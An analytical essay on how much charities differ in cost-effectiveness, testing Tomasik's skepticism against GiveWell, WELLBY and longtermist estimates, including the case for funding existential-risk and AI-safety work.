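The estimated gap between cash transfers and GiveWell's top charities narrowed when GiveWell counted more of the effects of cash. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households, recounts in *Giving directly still means giving well* that GiveWell began requiring its top charities to be 10 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) then raised the estimate for cash to 3 to 4 times its earlier value. The main reason was that recipients' spending also helps their neighbours, whose consumption gains GiveWell put at 60 to 70 per cent of the recipients' own. A charity that was 10 times as cost-effective as cash under the old estimate would be only about 2.5 to 3.3 times as cost-effective under the new one.

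On lives saved alone, the gap is much wider. Taking a surprisingly favourable preliminary study at face value, GiveWell calculated that saving a life through cash transfers costs about $100,000, or 18 to 33 times the $3,000 to $5,500 it costs through GiveWell's top charities. This supports Tomasik's warning against judging charities by a single measure. But a reader pointed out that GiveWell had not counted the same economic spillovers for health charities. A staff member expected those spillovers to be smaller but said GiveWell hoped to investigate them. Counting them may restore part of the gap.

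There is less evidence on how much charities in general differ. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola and colleagues asked how much more cost-effective the best charities helping the world's poorest people are than the average one. The median answer was 1.5 times among American lay people, 50 among effective altruists and 100 among 45 experts. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 14 to 200. These are opinions, and Todd suggests that many of the experts may have been thinking of charities' past results, which differ more than a donor could have predicted.

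Plant and colleagues compared estimates for charities themselves, using the WELLBY, a one-point rise in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. Across 19 charities, the cost per WELLBY ranged from $9 for Pure Earth's campaign against lead exposure in Ghana to $8,691 for Football Beyond Borders, which supports British schoolchildren, a 942-fold difference. The five best charities, all in low- and middle-income countries, were 142 times as cost-effective as seven British ones.

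This is probably the best evidence against Tomasik, but the sample is small and unrepresentative. One of the four evaluators, the Happier Lives Institute, searched for the most cost-effective charities, while the others mostly assessed British charities that had requested an assessment or were convenient to study. Within each evaluator's list, the best charity was only 5 to 44 times as cost-effective as the worst. The figure for Pure Earth is based on two studies without random assignment. The gap is also sensitive to any effects omitted from the estimates. If both charities had a further benefit worth 1 per cent of Pure Earth's, the ratio would fall from 942 to about 91.

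The Happier Lives Institute's *Giving to others*, which keeps the review up to date, now covers 27 interventions. Pure Earth still ranks first and guide dogs rank last, roughly estimated to be more than 4,000 times less cost-effective. Very different charities can therefore differ by a factor of thousands on one measure of direct benefit. Tomasik would expect side effects to shrink these differences, but nobody has measured the side effects.

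Giving What We Can has become more careful about such comparisons. It used to say that "the best charities are 100x better than others", and now prefers "You can often have 100x more impact by donating to the best charities". *Comparing effective giving to other forms of charitable donations* explains that some readers took the old wording to mean better than most other charities, which was a stronger claim than Giving What We Can wanted to make. It adds that a further donation to a superb charity isn't 100 times better if the charity already has all the money it can use, and that the comparison depends on what the donor values. Tomasik had made similar points, but the explanation doesn't mention him, and other critics may have prompted the change.

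Telling people how much charities differ affects how they choose to give. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* reports an experiment in which participants divided a hypothetical $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Among those told that the best charities were 100 times as effective as the average, 56 per cent gave everything to the better one, compared with 37 per cent of those given no figure and 38 per cent of those told 1.5 times.

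### What smaller gaps change

Smaller gaps are no reason to give to a worse charity, but they do change how hard a charity should compete for other charities' donors. Tomasik imagines a fundraiser who can, with the same effort, raise either $500 from people who would not otherwise have donated or $600 from people who would have given to other charities. Suppose the fundraiser's charity does k times as much good per dollar as the others. The new donors are then worth 500k. The existing donors are worth 600k − 600, because the other charities lose their $600. So it is better to take the existing donors only if

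600k − 600 > 500k, or k > 6.

If k is 3, attracting new donors does 1,500 units of good and taking existing donors from other charities does 1,200. If k is 1,000, taking existing donors does almost 20 per cent more good. Both results assume that the other charities do good. If they do harm, taking their donors does more good than attracting new ones, whatever k is.

Advice to a hesitant donor also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the donor would certainly support a familiar charity but might reject an odd-sounding one and then give nothing. If the odd-sounding charity is 100 times as good, it is worth recommending even with a 2 per cent chance of acceptance, but if it is only 5 times as good, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. Tomasik also thinks that smaller gaps slightly weaken the case for recruiting people to effective altruism when they already do useful work elsewhere. If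 their new work is three times as good as their old work, the gain is two thirds of what it would be if they had been doing nothing.

The same reasoning applies to careers. Someone with a rare talent for one field may reluctantly enter another because a rough estimate makes it look vastly more important. If the other field is 5 times as important but they would be 10 times as productive in their own, they would do twice as much good by staying. But if the other field is 1,000 times as important, hardly anyone would be talented enough to do more good by staying.

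Todd thinks gaps between causes are often a hundredfold or a thousandfold, even after allowing for errors, so he considers choosing the right problem more important than finding the best solution to it. The gaps in his own datasets are smaller. Health interventions in poor countries averaged somewhat over 20 times as much healthy life per dollar as those in the UK, and US education programmes were about four times as cost-effective as criminal justice reforms. His larger figures depend on a separate argument about how much problems differ in importance.

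## Does work on existential risk and AI safety still come out far ahead?

Tomasik answered the figure of 10^30 by pointing out that ordinary work affects the whole future too. Take again a dollar spent on preventing extinction, which raises the chance of a good future of value V by p, and a dollar given to a rural clinic, which raises it by q and does direct good b. If p and q are both positive, the first dollar does

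pV / (qV + b)

times as much good as the second. This ratio stays below p/q however large V is. It also stays below pV/b, which is what the ratio would be if the clinic had no effect on the future. So a vast future cannot make the ratio 10^30 by itself.

A vast future can still determine which charity is better, even if the difference is small. In a later essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares a charity that soon helps billions of animals with one that has no short-term benefits but is 1 per cent better at improving the far future. He assumes that future contains at least 10^38 beings for 10^10 years. The second charity then does about 1 per cent more good overall, and it stays ahead unless he discounts both charities' long-term effects by a factor of more than about 10^37.

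Tomasik also doubts that people can tell which projects will matter most in the long run. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who knew almost nothing of modern science or economics. They would almost certainly have misjudged which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and better institutions would help. The example suggests that p is smaller than it looks for narrow projects. It is less informative about a clinic, because promoting peace in 1800 for the sake of later centuries would also have been aimed at the future.

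Tomasik did not dismiss narrow projects either. He was unimpressed by the Singularity Institute's plans in 2008, but he later called its work "among the best being done right now" and tentatively encouraged people to donate to it.

### How large is the remaining gap?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that what people do now matters chiefly for its effects on the far future. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. On these figures, $100 lowers existential risk by one part in a trillion. They multiply this by three estimates of the expected number of future people and compare the results with bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. They deliberately leave out the long-run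 effects of bednets.

In *Comment on 'What is the expected effect of poverty alleviation efforts'* (2015), the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that cash transfers may slightly raise or lower existential risk, but that a donor who worries about this can offset the effect with a small gift to a charity that works on the risk directly. If $1 given to that charity changes existential risk as much as $1,000 given to a poverty charity, the two differ by a factor of 1,000 on that measure. The last column of the table applies the same ratio to bednets and assumes that they reduce the risk.

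| Expected future people | Lives gained from $100 on AI safety | Ratio to bednets, direct effect only | Ratio with bednets' side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 40 million | 1,000 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 4,000 | 800 |

Once the side effect is included, the number of future people hardly matters to the comparison, as Tomasik argued. But a gap of about 1,000 times remains. This is the best answer to Tomasik because it accepts his premise that everything may affect the far future, and adds that some things may affect it a thousand times as much as others. The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, though. Shulman's own illustration used a main effect of 100 and a side effect of 1, a ratio within Tomasik's range.

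V also cancels when a donor compares two ways of preventing extinction, but Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for different ways still differ enormously. On their main estimate of the number of future people, $100 is worth 1 trillion lives if spent on AI safety, 200 million if spent on pandemic preparedness and 300,000 if spent on finding large asteroids. These estimates make AI safety 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic preparedness and more than 3 million times as cost-effective as asteroid detection.

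The AI figure is based on judgement, and the pandemic figure on a deliberately conservative estimate for general health spending. The asteroid gap is harder to dismiss, since the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km wide hitting Earth in the next century is only about 1 in 150 million. Tomasik could reply that searching for asteroids also trains scientists and gives countries practice at cooperating. If those side effects were worth a thousandth as much as AI safety work, the gap would fall from a factor of 3 million to about 1,000.

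### Doubts about the estimates

The ratio also depends on how long a change to the future lasts. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) compares spending $1 million on cash transfers with spending it on reducing existential risk. It assumes that the second option raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14, and that humanity then spreads through space if it survives. Later events, such as another catastrophe, can wipe out the effect of the spending. The table shows how the result changes with the yearly rate of such events.

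| Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | Extra long-term value, as a multiple of the cash transfers' short-term value |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.00018 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 111,000 |
| 0.000001 | 158 million |

The largest of these multiples differs from the ratio of the two options' total effects, which would be about 100 if cash transfers improved the chance of survival by a hundredth as much as work on existential risk. The smallest multiple matters more for Tomasik's question because it means that work on existential risk could turn out to be worse than cash transfers.

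In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high because they ignore other dangers, including those in later centuries. He re-examined a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. One model estimated that this would cost $31 to $1,600 per year of life gained. When Thorstad assumed a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century and counted only the reduction in risk this century, the cost rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. With a 1 per cent risk per century, it was still $3,000 to $150,000. If existential risk soon falls to a permanently low level, preventing extinction now is worth far more than these figures imply.

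Thorstad also changed one assumption in a later version of Tarsney's model. He allowed settlers a thousand years to build up each new planet, which slowed expansion from a tenth to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. At the level of risk where the two options had been equally good, the short-term option became 500 times as good as the long-term one.

These criticisms reduce V, which lowers the limit pV/b. Tomasik's argument concerns the other limit, p/q, which matters when V is enormous. The gap can therefore reach a factor of thousands only if the future is valuable enough to outweigh present benefits and an ordinary charity has very little effect on that future.

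Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, give a reason to doubt that ordinary work has so little effect. The usual argument for focusing on preventing extinction assumes that the population would recover from any smaller disaster. They found that it would if natural resources limit the population, but not in standard models where fertility depends on parents' economic choices. In those models, a disaster that destroys 1 per cent of people and 1 per cent of capital leaves every later generation 1 per cent smaller.

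Suppose that saving lives works the same way in reverse. Saving one person out of 8 billion would make every later generation larger by one part in 8 billion. Spending $100 on bednets, which saves 0.025 lives, would then add about three parts in a trillion to the value of the future, three times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety. This is hard to believe, because the effect would have to last as long as humanity does, and bednets don't add capital in proportion to the lives they save. But even a much weaker effect would bring the gap between bednets and AI safety within Tomasik's range.

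Holden Karnofsky was more sceptical about finding projects with a large p. In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), he accepted that future generations may receive most of the good that people do, but gave only limited weight to Bostrom's astronomical numbers. He thought that people who took solid opportunities to do something useful, such as those who developed the steam engine, had a better record of improving the future than people who acted on speculative arguments about it. He argued that when there is no excellent opportunity to shape the far future, providing a small but reliable benefit now may be the best way to help it.

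That record is weak evidence about the ratio because it includes the inventions that changed the world but leaves out the many useful projects that had no lasting effect. Also, few people had ever deliberately tried to shape the far future. Karnofsky himself considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, though not clearly the most important one.

### Changing the future without preventing extinction

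Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 that Bostrom's reasoning supports trajectory changes in general, and that preventing extinction isn't necessarily the best way to bring them about. For example, the US Constitution could easily have been different and has been hard to change since, whereas someone else would have invented the light bulb later if Edison had not. Beckstead thought that better education, science and politics might produce many small, lasting changes that nobody could predict. This gives ordinary work more ways to affect the future, although he did not conclude that broad efforts are better than narrow ones.

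Bostrom replied that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures are either very good or very bad. Humanity either goes extinct or it doesn't, and civilisations that are good enough might all eventually approach the best possible path. In that case, small improvements to institutions would make little lasting difference, and a clinic would affect the far future mainly by changing the chance of catastrophe.

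*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that futures probably don't divide so neatly. A permanent dictator, for example, could create almost anything from the worst society to the best. The paper also describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, so the choice that minimises existential risk is the worse one.

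This makes preventing extinction less special, but it need not narrow the gap between charities. *Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes deliberate ways to improve the future, such as spreading power among the institutions that will govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If lasting changes are possible, a specialist charity may be much better than a clinic at causing them. Tomasik wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that there is much more room to change how the future goes than to change whether humanity survives.

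In his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik fears that preventing extinction could greatly increase suffering by making it more likely that humanity colonises space, so by his values some work on existential risk may do harm. He compares the Foundational Research Institute, which studies how to reduce suffering in the far future, with the Humane Slaughter Association, which reduces the suffering of animals at slaughter. He suspects that work aimed at the far future has the higher expected value, since it would be a coincidence if charities with other aims were just as good at improving it. But there are many more short-term charities, and one of them might happen to have better long-term effects.

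The essay makes a weaker claim about far-future charities, that they are not millions of times better and "probably not even" thousands of times better, whereas in 2014 Tomasik thought that most charities differ by at most a factor of hundreds. He reasons that all charities have side effects on the future. This shows that the gap is finite, but not that it is below a thousand. He also wants to give at least 40 per cent of his resources to short-term work, but mainly because he feels a need to prevent extreme suffering now.

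### When similar minds make similar choices

Tomasik's most speculative argument is that a person deciding whether to help someone nearby may in effect be deciding for everyone who thinks the same way. He imagines one action that reduces expected future suffering by 10^-20 per cent by influencing how advanced AI develops. A second action looks trivial because it prevents only a little suffering now, but it also implies slightly different decisions by about 10^40 future people. This reduces total suffering by 10^-19 per cent, which makes the second action ten times as good as the first.

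He made up the numbers to explain the idea and called the example unrealistic. He also warned that short-term help might imply worse choices by others. Even if the idea is right, it applies equally to someone who gives to reduce existential risk. That donor also reasons like many other people, so the value of the gift may grow by as much.

### AI safety as a test case

AI safety is the attempt to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Tomasik guessed that in 2014 it had about $1 million a year in funding. Because so few people worked on it, each extra dollar seemed to achieve a great deal. But he expected AI safety to become a recognised part of computer science, which would make early work a tiny share of the total. In late 2017 he added that this prediction seemed to have largely come true.

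In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tomasik thought might exceed everything donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the previous decade. By 2020 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was spending just under $30 million a year on AI safety and policy. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless described the field as extremely neglected, because no other major foundation had made it a key focus.

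Early donations to a cause can look more valuable than they are. Suppose that every doubling of total spending brings the same amount of progress. When the total is $1 million, another dollar brings 1,000 times as much immediate progress as it would at $1 billion. But if other people are going to spend the $1 billion anyway, a dollar given early raises the final total by only one dollar, so it adds no more to eventual progress than a dollar given later.

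Tomasik himself raised the main objection, which is that the field may grow because of the early work, and that preparing the way for later funding may be the most important thing early donors do. If the first $1 million brings about even 10 per cent of the later $1 billion, each early dollar raises $100. The field's history fits both views. Other funders did arrive, but Tomasik thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had set off the sudden rise in interest, which suggests that a little early work had a large effect.

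The timing of later funding also matters, because money that arrives after the important decisions cannot replace earlier funding. Tomasik wrote after Musk's gift that the most serious problems were many decades away, but AI has since advanced so quickly that this estimate looks much too long.

### If a small group shapes the future

Tomasik later conceded that gaps in cost-effectiveness could be somewhat larger if donors can identify a small group that will largely shape the future. AI development seems to fit that condition, since a few companies build the most capable systems. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that the arrival of AGI could lock in the distribution of power for a very long time.

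But Tomasik made this exception only for groups that aren't extremely well known, and the companies are famous. They also don't depend on donations, and governments and investors already try to influence them. A donor could instead support a little-known research group whose safety methods the companies might adopt, or a small organisation that advises the officials who regulate the companies. Tomasik's exception may apply to such groups.

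The size of the gap depends on how concentrated influence is. Suppose AI safety organisations spend $1 billion a year and have 1 per cent of all influence over the long-term future, while the rest of the world economy, at roughly $100 trillion a year, has the other 99 per cent. The average dollar spent on AI safety then has about 1,000 times as much influence as the average dollar spent elsewhere. If the organisations' share is 0.01 per cent, the factor is only 10, and if it is 10 per cent, about 11,000. Nobody knows the true share, and the next dollar may achieve much less than the average one.

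Mistakes also do more damage when an organisation has more influence. Tomasik warned that some AI research may be harmful, and wanted work on ethical and social questions to move faster than purely technical work. A donor who finds an organisation with 1,000 times the usual influence still has to work out whether that influence is making the future better or worse.
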